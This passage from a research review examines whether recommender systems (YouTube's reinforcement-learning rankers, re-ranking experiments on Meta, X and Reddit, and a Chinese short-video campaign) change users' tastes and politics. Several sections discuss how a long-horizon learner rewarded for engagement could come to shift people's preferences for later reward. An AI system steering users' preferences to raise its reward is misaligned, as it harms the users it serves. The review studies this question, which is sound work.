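where *r*₀ is the immediate reward, the other terms are later rewards and γ is the discount factor. The sum runs over 4 to 10 hours.

This training therefore credits a video for what the user watches later that evening, but not for a taste that leads to more viewing next month. If the cooking enthusiast from the earlier example visits once a day, her habit takes 100 days to form, so the training would never connect the first cooking video with her later clicks. It could still favour a video that makes people want more of the same within the hour.

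The learner also had to train on records of what older recommenders had shown, which can bias its choices. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and an old system that mostly showed the lower-value ones. By their formula, a learner that ignores the bias ends up choosing the best item only 4.5% of the time, as often as the worst. Their correction gives more weight to choices that the new system favours and the old one rarely made.

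To keep training stable, they corrected for differences between the old and new systems only in the current choice, not in the recommendations that followed. The rewards credited to a video therefore depend partly on what older systems recommended after it. This makes elaborate strategies harder to discover. For example, the polarising sequence in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation would appear to bring little reward in the records unless earlier systems had often produced similar sequences. Continual retraining could still build up such a strategy in stages.

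Chen and colleagues tested three changes on live traffic, one after another:

| Change | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on data from partly random recommendations | +0.07% | Not given |
| Correcting for older systems' choices | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Adapting the correction to pages with several videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |

The largest gain came from adapting the correction to pages that show more than one video. With the page size set to 16, the adapted correction strongly raises a good video's probability while it is low, but almost stops once it reaches 50%, which leaves room for other good videos. None of the three gains measures the effect of the longer horizon, because the new and old versions in each test used the same reward.

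The figures are also weak evidence about users' welfare. Chen and colleagues inferred that people were enjoying themselves more when they watched more videos without spending more time, but also counted it as an improvement when people spent more time on slightly fewer videos. The tests lasted several days and did not track changes in taste.

### The same homepage with a longer horizon

A second YouTube system provides a comparison much closer to the one needed to separate the two accounts. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) changed the existing homepage recommender to rank videos by estimated long-term engagement instead of expected immediate engagement. They kept the neural network's structure, its inputs and the other predictions in the ranking the same.

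The state consists of the user's history and fixed attributes. The action is a slate, the set of videos on the page, and the reward is engagement. The number of possible slates is enormous, so the method, called SlateQ, values each video separately:

value of a slate = the sum, over its videos, of (chance that the user picks the video) × (long-term value if she does).

The long-term value is the engagement with the video plus the expected value of the next homepage visit, discounted by the time between visits. A ten-minute video that usually precedes an hour of viewing can therefore outrank a twenty-minute video that people leave after watching. Ie and colleagues capped the horizon at *N* days but did not disclose *N*.

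The live test ran for three weeks on a small share of users. Throughout the test, users with the long-horizon version had significantly more engaging sessions than users with the myopic one. The company, catalogue and audience were the same for both versions, so the longer horizon very probably caused the increase.

The new system may have increased engagement by finding videos that satisfied people and brought them back, or by learning which topics lead to long sessions. It may also have changed what people wanted, as the long-horizon recommender did in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. In Ie and colleagues' simulator, a long-horizon learner scored about 2% higher than a myopic one and recommended items of higher average quality. The two simulations had different rules, so they can't show which explanation applies to YouTube.

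In 2015, Hohnhold and colleagues on Google's advertising team had published a method that could have narrowed the possibilities. If YouTube had given both groups the same homepage for a few weeks after the test, any remaining difference in what they watched would have been a lasting effect of the earlier feed. Neither YouTube paper reports such a period.

### Industry training in 2025 and 2026

YouTube has continued to pursue long-run goals, often by using short-run predictions. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a deployed system that takes predictions of users' immediate behaviour and learns to combine them into a page that maximises long-term satisfaction. For an earlier stage of recommendation, *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how YouTube and Google DeepMind adapted a large language model to nominate videos by predicting what the user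 will click next. A handcrafted reward determines how much each click in the training data counts, so the objective is myopic unless that reward includes later outcomes.

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube ranks videos on its watch page. The ranking model uses reinforcement learning, with a reward based on users' behaviour within a session. Agents built on Google's Gemini language model propose changes to the ranking model's code, including the reward, and train the candidates. Another agent picks the most promising candidates for live tests and compares them on long-run measures that take days or weeks to collect, which the company calls north star metrics. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final results.

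To redesign the reward, an agent searched user logs for patterns, such as a link between sharing a video and watching for longer. It then proposed a new term for whether the user is actively engaging with the site. Adding this term raised the main YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and the metric for that part of the site by 0.17%. The paper doesn't name the metrics, and it identifies the other parts of the reward only by labels such as "factorA".

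The arrangement resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, where selection among short-sighted learners brought back behavior that served later reward. The ranking model's own training doesn't capture an influence on users whose benefit comes after the session ends, but a version that happened to exert that influence could win the live test. The agents run around 100 experiments a week, while human engineers run between one and ten or so, so there are more versions to select from. Wang and colleagues don't report whether any winning version succeeded by changing users' tastes. The gains are also tiny, and a test lasting weeks would miss a benefit that takes months to appear.

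Other companies also tend to train on quick signals and judge the results by slower ones. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that a retention measure rose by 0.162% in month-long tests on groups of tens of millions of daily users, a gain equivalent to about a million extra users a day. *SaFRO* (2026), on search in a short-video app, describes retention as a better sign of satisfaction than clicks but too noisy and delayed to train on directly. Its substitute reward gives no credit for a search that the user has to rephrase. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) adds several later outcomes to the training of a recommender on a visual discovery platform, but avoids methods like REINFORCE because they are often hard to train and deploy.

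A feed that uses reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily plan ahead. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, point out that deployed systems such as the video recommender OneRec use reinforcement learning mainly to make one model agree with another model's ranking. Their own music recommender does optimise whole sessions. A like counts for 1 and a full play for 0.1, and a like ten tracks later counts about a third as much as an immediate one. They tested it only on recorded data.

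Outsiders still don't have enough information to judge the incentive at YouTube. YouTube's public guide, *Recommendations*, mentions satisfaction surveys alongside viewing behaviour, likes and subscriptions, but the company has not published how much weight each signal gets. A reward based mostly on surveys could have very different effects from one based mostly on watch time, even over the same time horizon. YouTube also hasn't disclosed the time horizon its current systems optimise over, or whether it tests for lasting changes in what people want.

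### Tracing real viewers

While YouTube's engineers were publishing these methods, journalists and campaigners were warning that the site led people towards political extremes. Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) carried out the first large quantitative test of this claim in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*. They collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels and sorted the channels into mainstream media and three groups of increasing extremity: the Intellectual Dark Web, the alt-lite and the alt-right. They used more than 72 million comments to follow individual commenters over the years.

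The three groups increasingly shared an audience, and commenters consistently moved from milder channels to more extreme ones. A large share of the people who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented on the other two groups' videos. This is more direct evidence of long-term change in real people than any of the later designs provides. But the comments don't show how people found the videos. The researchers also collected more than 2 million recommendations between May and July 2019, which show where YouTube could have sent people, but not which recommendations the commenters had followed. Friends, links on other sites and political events could also have led commenters to the more extreme channels.

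For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues combined surveys with 2020 browsing data from 1,181 Americans. Most viewing of alternative and extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. These people often subscribed to the channels or reached them through external links. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw the channels recommended.

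That makes it unlikely that YouTube was leading large numbers of people from neutral videos to extremist ones in 2020. The study doesn't show where the resentment came from, or what recommendations had led people to subscribe in the first place. It also began after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019, so it can't rule out a stronger effect in the years that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied.

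### Bots that copy a viewer's history

A browsing record can't show what a person would have watched without the recommendations. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used pairs of bots to address this problem in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023; journal version 2024). They created more than 150 Google accounts and trained each bot on videos a real person had watched, playing each video for half as long as that person had. One bot then continued with the person's actual choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules, such as always taking the first suggestion.

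On average, the bots that relied on recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the real people had chosen. The difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan material. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside each video adjusted within about 30 videos, and the homepage more slowly. YouTube had been using REINFORCE to train at least one component with a longer horizon since at least 2018, and its recommendations were steering these viewers towards the centre.

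Bots are well suited to measuring how a recommender responds to a given history because researchers control that history exactly. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (2026) sends bots to read political news or misinformation on other websites, then checks whether their YouTube homepages change. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) examines YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Each bot starts with no history, opens a random news video and lets autoplay choose the next four, while the program records 20 recommendations at every step.

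But a bot has no preferences for the feed to change. Its program fixes how it responds before the audit starts, and watching 1,000 conspiracy videos does not change that. Bot audits can therefore test how viewing history affects recommendations, but not how recommendations affect viewers' preferences.

Starting a bot from a real person's history doesn't solve the problem, because a feed may already have shaped that history. The football fan's taste rose from 60% to 90% because a feed kept showing her football. A bot that inherits her history and follows a feed now offering 80% football will watch less of it than she does, so the feed will appear to moderate her taste. This correctly estimates the feed's current contribution, but it treats the taste that the feed created earlier as her own. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' result is strong evidence against a feed that constantly pushes people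 beyond what they would choose, but it can't show how they came to want what they choose.

### Experiments on an imitation YouTube

Showing that a feed changes people requires an experiment that randomly assigns feeds to human participants. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four such experiments with nearly 9,000 participants for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube, with real videos and real YouTube recommendations. Some participants received a balanced selection, and others received a slanted one designed to imitate a filter bubble or a rabbit hole. Participants chose what to watch and answered questions about their political views.

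The slanted recommendations had limited effects on those views. With so many participants, the researchers are unlikely to have missed a large immediate effect. However, participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes before the survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Someone who watches YouTube for an hour a day watches about 950 times that much in a year.

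Influence doesn't necessarily keep accumulating over all those hours. Ads blindness among Google's searchers changed for a while and then settled at a new level. But this took long enough that the advertising team usually ran its studies for about three months, and a 23-minute test would have found almost no ads blindness. Political opinions may change faster or more slowly than attitudes to adverts, or hardly at all, and a short study can't distinguish a slow effect from no effect. To measure slow changes, researchers have to alter feeds that people already use, as some have done on other platforms.

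Opinions are also only one kind of preference. A series of videos might leave a person's views on immigration unchanged but give them a new interest in political argument, and a learning algorithm rewarded for watch time could earn more reward from that interest than from any change in views.

### Whether YouTube's learners sought to change viewers

Liu and colleagues' result bears indirectly on the incentive at YouTube. A learner that counts rewards over 4 to 10 hours can increase its reward by changing a viewer's politics only if the change happens quickly enough to affect that day's viewing. If even a deliberately slanted feed barely moves people's views in one sitting, the system that Chen and colleagues described could have gained little reward this way. This argument is weaker for SlateQ, whose horizon of *N* days is undisclosed, and for tastes that change faster than political views.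 It also assumes that a learner could not find a much more persuasive sequence of videos than the researchers did.

The audits are even less direct evidence of whether a recommender optimizes for later reward. Extreme videos also get immediate clicks, so finding that YouTube promoted them would not have shown that it was optimizing for later reward. The mostly reassuring findings don't rule this out either, because a recommender might cultivate interests unrelated to politics, such as gaming or true crime, and auditors who classify videos from left to right would miss this.

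YouTube could build on Ie and colleagues' experiment to test directly whether a long-horizon recommender learns to change people's tastes. It would train two such recommenders on the same reward, one of them with a path-specific objective. If the two chose different videos, and the ordinary one gave up immediate viewing for recommendations that left people with new tastes, there would be good reason to think it had learned to change them. YouTube could then put both groups of users on the same feed to see whether the new tastes lasted, and survey people on whether they were glad of them. The hardest part would be estimating what each person's tastes would otherwise have been. Outside auditors can't run this test because they don't control the training reward, and YouTube has not published such a test.

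## Experiments on live feeds at Meta, X and Reddit

Researchers have altered users' feeds on Facebook, Instagram, X and Reddit, then surveyed those users days or months later. Some experiments switched a platform's ranking on or off, and others changed which posts the ranking favoured. Most measured affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political party and towards the other. Participants typically rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

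### Switching off the ranking at Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, Meta's researchers and 17 outside academics ran a series of experiments. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best known of them. The team recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw posts in chronological order, newest first, while the rest kept the usual ranking.

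People found the chronological feed much less engaging. Eckles (2023) reports in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* that they spent 21% less time on Facebook. Some of that time went to TikTok and YouTube, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, so participants were still partly exposed to algorithmic ranking. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut exposure to uncivil posts by almost half. Yet over the three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

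Other experiments in the series had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that showing 23,377 users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources had no measurable effect on eight attitudes. Removing reshared posts did not detectably change polarisation either. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing political adverts for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation, turnout or views of the candidates.

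Guess and colleagues suggested that three months might be too short. They also pointed out that participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which could influence what those friends passed on. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor whom the project appointed to observe its work, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had limited the academics' independence by setting the agenda.

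The experiments could also have missed small effects. Eckles, who used to work for Facebook, notes that the standard errors on the survey results were at least 0.01 standard deviations. With a standard error of 0.01, an estimate has to reach about 0.02 to be statistically significant. The experiment would therefore miss a true effect of 0.02 about half the time. Eckles had predicted effects of that size or smaller before seeing the results. In the unweighted data, however, he found a drop of 0.035 standard deviations in news knowledge among people with the chronological feed.

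Cunningham, a former economist at Facebook and Twitter, concludes in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that the experiments rule out only effects on affective polarisation larger than about 0.03 standard deviations. Polarisation in the United States grew by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. He thinks the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, because the experiments change one person's feed for a short time and leave friends and family as they were. He still doubts that social media caused most of the growth, which began 20 years before the platforms existed and did not happen in many other countries.

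### Emergency measures during the experiment

Meta changed the control feed while the experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit claims of voter fraud. The control group therefore used an emergency version of the algorithm for part of the study. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

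Bagchi and colleagues used separate data from Meta and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% after election day and stayed low until March 2021. The original study had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Suppose untrustworthy sources supplied 100 of every 1,000 posts in the chronological feed and 59 in the algorithmic one. If the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic feed's number by 24%, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 such posts, which is 22% fewer than in the chronological feed, rather than 41% fewer.

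This is only a rough guide, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and about 40 of the experiment's 90 days came before the election. Bagchi and colleagues also couldn't establish when most of the changes took effect, because Meta hasn't published the dates. *Science*, which had published the original study, printed their criticism with an editorial urging caution about the study's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

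The criticism applies most directly to the finding about misinformation. It affects the finding about attitudes less directly. If the emergency feed was milder than the usual one, comparing it with a chronological feed provides weaker evidence of how the usual feed affects people. The experiment is also old by industry standards. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in summer 2021, under pressure from TikTok.

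The episode supports part of the sociotechnical account. Meta's managers decided to reduce the spread of untrustworthy news, did so within weeks, and later reversed the decision. Bagchi and colleagues cite employees who said in internal documents and interviews that the company reversed it for the sake of growth.

### Switching the ranking on at X

Almost all experiments of this kind remove an algorithm from people who have used it for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the reverse, giving the algorithm to people who had been using the chronological feed. In 2023, X let users choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. When the study began, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed and 24% had chosen the chronological one.

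The researchers worked without X's help. They recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. The 4,965 people who completed the study spent an average of seven weeks on their assigned feed in the summer of 2023. Some had to switch feeds and the rest stayed where they were, so the study is in effect two experiments, one for each direction of switching. The table shows how much each switch changed people's answers, in percentage points, compared with those who stayed on their original feed.

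| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

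Only the figures in the first column are statistically significant. The second column covers the larger group, about 3,760 people who started with the algorithm on, compared with about 1,200 who started with it off, so a lack of participants doesn't explain its null results. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and switching it off produced no detectable movement back. Neither switch significantly changed which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

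This is the clearest evidence so far that a commercial feed can change what its users think, because the participants were real users on their own accounts and were randomly assigned to switch or not. The effects on opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views changed little. The effects may also be specific to X in 2023, when inflation, immigration and the Trump investigations were current issues and people's views on them were less settled than the party loyalties many have held for decades.

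Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts under each setting. The share of conservative posts was 17.1% in the algorithmic feed and 14.6% in the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts differed by only one percentage point. The algorithmic feed had a smaller share of posts from news organisations (11.3%, against 26.7% in the chronological feed) and a larger share from political activists (27.3%, against 21.5%). Its posts also had more likes, with an average of about 13,200, against 2,800 in the chronological feed.

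These figures don't show why conservative posts did well. A ranking trained on engagement might favour them because they drew more responses, or X might have adjusted the system to promote them. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm promoted right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform. Musk's wishes therefore can't fully explain the effect, although they could have added to it.

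### Accounts that users go on following

Gauthier and colleagues think the two switches had different effects because people keep following accounts that the algorithm showed them. Someone who tries the algorithmic feed might see a post from a conservative activist and follow the account. If they later return to the chronological feed, the activist's posts will appear there too, because that feed shows posts from everyone they follow.

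The researchers checked this by looking up whom 2,387 participants followed at the end of the study. People who had switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists than those who had not. There was no such increase for liberal accounts or news outlets. The researchers then compared what both groups would have seen in a chronological feed. The share of posts by conservative accounts was nine percentage points, or 60%, higher for those who had used the algorithm. Ranking cannot explain that difference, because the feeds compared were all chronological. The groups' chronological feeds had shown no such difference before the experiment.

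The same mechanism would explain Meta's results. People in the 2020 experiments had already used algorithmic recommendations for years, and they kept the same friends, pages and groups when the ranking was turned off. The experiment at X also found no effect from turning the algorithm off, but it did find one from turning it on. An auditor who tested only the first change would have concluded that X's algorithm didn't affect people's politics. The YouTube audits that started bots from real viewers' histories could similarly miss the effects of earlier recommendations.

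Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether also fit this explanation, because leaving removes both the followed accounts and the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. Another, during the 2020 election, found that deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although the result did not meet the threshold its researchers had set in advance.

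The explanation isn't proven, though. The researchers randomised feeds but not whom people followed, so some other effect of the algorithm could have caused both the new follows and the new opinions. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older than other users, more often had a university education and read more hard news. Reweighting the sample for such differences left the results much the same, but it cannot correct for traits that the survey did not measure, such as a wish for control over one's feed. Gauthier and colleagues accept that such traits could contribute to the asymmetry, and that the effect of switching an algorithm on needs to be tested separately on other platforms.

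Even so, the result complicates the idea that a preference shift is a change inside a person's head. Part of what lasted was the list of accounts a user followed, which is stored on X's servers. The user chose these accounts from a selection the algorithm had shown her, and her choices continued to shape what she read.

### Ranking by engagement or by stated preference

Switching a whole algorithm on or off does not show which of its features matters. In February 2023, independent researchers studied Twitter's engagement-based ranking in the experiment that found users did not prefer the political tweets it chose for them. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the user would have seen under that ranking and the first ten from a chronological feed. The users then rated tweets from both sets in random order.

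Of the political tweets that the ranking selected, 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side and 62% expressed anger, compared with 38% and 52% in the chronological feed. After reading the tweets it selected, people felt worse about their opponents and slightly better about their own side. The ranking showed them more political tweets from the other side than the chronological feed did, so it did not put them in a filter bubble, but the tweets they saw from opponents were often angry.

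The researchers next sorted the same 20 or so tweets by whether each user wanted to see more like them. This stated-preference ranking reduced anger and hostility, but almost entirely by removing tweets from the other side. A left-wing user, for instance, would see fewer attacks on the left and about as many on the right. Ranking by stated preference can therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more like an echo chamber. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between tweets that a user liked equally, they kept the gain in satisfaction and avoided most of the shift toward an echo chamber.

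The experiment measured how people felt right after reading a tweet, and those feelings may not last. It also used only about 20 tweets per user, whereas a platform chooses among thousands and might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested whether hostile posts change people's feelings over a longer period. *Science* published the study in 2025. The researchers built a browser extension that intercepts and reorders a user's X feed before it appears on the screen. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, regard this as a partial answer to the basic problem that platforms rarely agree to experiments on their own algorithms.

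A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension treated a post as harmful if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. The 1,256 participants used X for three days with their ordinary feeds. For the next seven days, the extension either pushed the harmful posts far down a participant's feed or inserted extra ones, while the control groups' feeds kept their usual order.

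After the week, people who had seen fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on the thermometer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that run from nearly zero to more than four degrees. They are more convincing together than either is alone, because changing exposure in opposite directions moved feelings in opposite directions. About three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which means few could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

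Anger and sadness also changed in the short surveys within the feed, but a survey the day after the treatment ended showed no lasting effect on emotions. That survey was too early to show how long the change in feelings towards the other party lasted.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Piccardi and colleagues report no significant change in visits, time on X, likes or reshares, and suggest that a platform could adopt the milder ranking without losing much engagement. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on attitudes. Participants who saw a larger number of hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they viewed, compared with 0.52% in the control group. A doubling of reshares would matter a great deal to a company, but the experiment was too small to establish whether the difference was real.

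The researchers also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If so, a ranking based on engagement might spread hostility mainly by promoting politics in general, even if it did not favour hostile posts over moderate ones or pick them for their effect on readers.

### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

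The largest test of alternative feeds is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The organisers held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension applied the five algorithms to Facebook, Reddit and X on participants' desktop computers for up to six months around the 2024 US election. In the table, "bridging" posts are those that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, or that appeal to both parties.

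| Ranker | What it did to the feed | Change in polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved bridging posts and comments up | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insults, moral outrage and similar material down | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of the parties | Not significant |
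| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets | −0.044 |

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and formed the sample. The researchers had committed in advance to pooling the five rankers, and the pooled groups became 0.027 standard deviations less polarised than the control group. On the thermometer, the gap between the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, as people felt warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. They also trusted other people in general a little more.

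The rankers did not significantly change well-being, empathy towards the other party or support for political violence. Participants did not know more about the news either, even those whose ranker added news to their feeds.

The polarisation result needs some caution. Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes. If none of the rankers had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test. Three passed, which is less likely to happen by chance. All five rankers' estimates pointed towards less polarisation, but they shared a single control group, so an unusual control group would have shifted all five in the same direction. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others.

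### How much a small effect matters

A change of 0.027 standard deviations is hard to notice in any one person. A randomly chosen treated person would be less polarised than a randomly chosen control person about 51% of the time.

Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-degree narrowing with the growth of the thermometer gap in the United States, which has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. By that measure, the rankers undid two and a half years of growth. Cunningham's figures put the growth at 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or about 0.0275 a year, which would mean the rankers undid roughly one year. The two comparisons use different scales, and neither is obviously the right one.

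The researchers also compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found. But Piccardi's experiment measured only warmth towards the opposing party, whereas part of the 1.5 degrees comes from people cooling towards their own party. One-off conversations, adverts and quizzes designed to reduce polarisation have had larger effects, averaging 5.4 degrees, but these tend to fade, whereas a platform can keep a ranking in place for as long as it chooses.

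This result is consistent with Meta's. The effect of 0.027 is just below 0.03, which Cunningham considers the smallest effect that Meta's experiments could rule out. Jonathan Stray offers another explanation in the project's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*: Meta tested chronological order, fewer reshares and less like-minded content, none of which selects for constructive posts. Both explanations may be correct. Showing people more posts from the other side could leave them as polarised as before if many of those posts are angry.

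Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because the experiment could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. They also expect that less polarised users would share less polarising material with their friends, and that creators would have a reason to produce posts that bridge divides. These predictions are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them. Creators also adapt in ways that designers don't intend. The Fox News producer, for example, wrote divisive posts because Facebook rewarded comments. Some creators might learn to write posts that a classifier rates as compassionate but that are just as divisive.

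### The dispute over engagement

The full title of *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* refers to reducing polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". Stafford objects in *Another algorithm is possible* that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Someone active on all three would spend 15 seconds less a day on them in total.

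Both sides accept these numbers but disagree over whether to count a user's total time across platforms or the time spent on each one. Total time hardly changed, but each company earns money only from time on its own platform. Facebook and Reddit would each have lost a little engagement by adopting the average ranker, and X would have gained some. Stray and colleagues claim only that a better feed doesn't *necessarily* reduce engagement, and the result at X is enough to support that. It doesn't show that companies in general could switch without losing engagement.

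Nobody knows why X was different. Stafford speculates that its feed had become so infuriating that participants found the alternatives a relief, while Facebook's and Reddit's feeds were not yet that bad. Diverse Approval was the one exception among the rankers. It reduced time on X and had no significant effect on Facebook or Reddit.

The result at X fits poorly with a simple version of the convergence account. If the system had learned that polarising people kept them on the site, replacing its choices with friendlier ones should have reduced the time they spent there, but most of the rankers increased it. However, X ranks posts by predicted actions such as replies and reposts, so its system could have scored well by its own measure while reducing viewing time. It is at least as likely that the company had set a target that served neither its users nor its own interest in keeping them, as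 one would expect from the sociotechnical account.

Users also reported a worse experience with the re-ranked feeds. The researchers asked whether people had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection or seen something that affected them badly. Scores on this index fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news and unwelcome ideas are unpleasant, and that these rankers may have removed posts people valued. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranker reduced polarisation without a significant drop in reported experience, which makes it the most promising of the five.

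The original feeds and the new rankings both change people's attitudes without asking them, so it is hard to call the original feeds manipulative and the new ones benign. The designers of the new rankings openly aimed to change how users felt about their opponents, whereas nobody has shown that the platforms had this aim. If manipulation depends on whether users would endorse the influence, researchers would need to tell participants what the ranking was meant to do and ask whether they wanted it, which the surveys did not do.

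### A recommender that learned from a campaign to reduce its use

The experiments at X establish that a feed can change its users' attitudes, and the re-ranking experiments show that the ranking objective matters. None of them shows a recommender learning to change users because doing so increased its reward. The extensions used by Piccardi and colleagues and in the Challenge applied rules that researchers had written, and received no reward when users' feelings shifted. X's own system does learn from its users, but Gauthier and colleagues could see only the posts it selected, not the reward that led it to select them.

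One field experiment comes closer, because it followed a recommender as it kept learning. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps. For a week in 2022, the platform gave a small ranking boost to videos in which 28 celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. to a random tenth of users, for at most one video each.

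Late-night use in the treated group rose by 14.75%, and total use by about 2%. The boost ended after a week, but eight weeks later the treated group was still using the app 3.6% more at night than the control group. Only about 18% of the treated group had received a reminder, so the effect on those who saw one must have been considerably larger. Users who never opened the app late at night showed no effect, as expected if the reminders caused the increase.

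Luo and colleagues argue that the algorithm had shown some people too little celebrity entertainment to learn that they liked it. The reminders produced the missing data. Afterwards, the treated group's feeds contained slightly more games, anime, sport and celebrity videos, and the categories that had previously appeared alongside celebrity content tended to gain the most. A recommender rewarded for engagement had responded to a campaign against late-night viewing by providing more of it, though no one at the company intended this. The convergence account predicts this kind of outcome from optimisation for a simple goal.

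But the changes in the feed look too small to explain all of this. Games rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%, which is less than one extra video a day for someone who receives 400. For celebrity entertainment, the increase in the eight weeks after the campaign was about one extra video every three weeks. These are averages over the whole treated group, most of whom saw no reminder, so the change for those who did would be greater. People may also watch more games and anime at night, so staying up later could have shifted the mix by itself.

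The treated users also watched a larger share of the videos that the app offered them, in almost every category. The system may have become better at finding what they already liked, as Luo and colleagues believe, or the users may have formed a stronger habit of watching at night. In the second case, the recommender would have benefited from a change in its users as well as learning about them. The researchers inferred what the system had learned from the videos it later recommended. To find out whether it had cultivated the habit, they would need to know what its training rewarded and whether it had recommended videos that kept people coming back at night over ones they would have watched immediately.

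## Audits that cover users as well as algorithms, and the EU cases against TikTok and Meta

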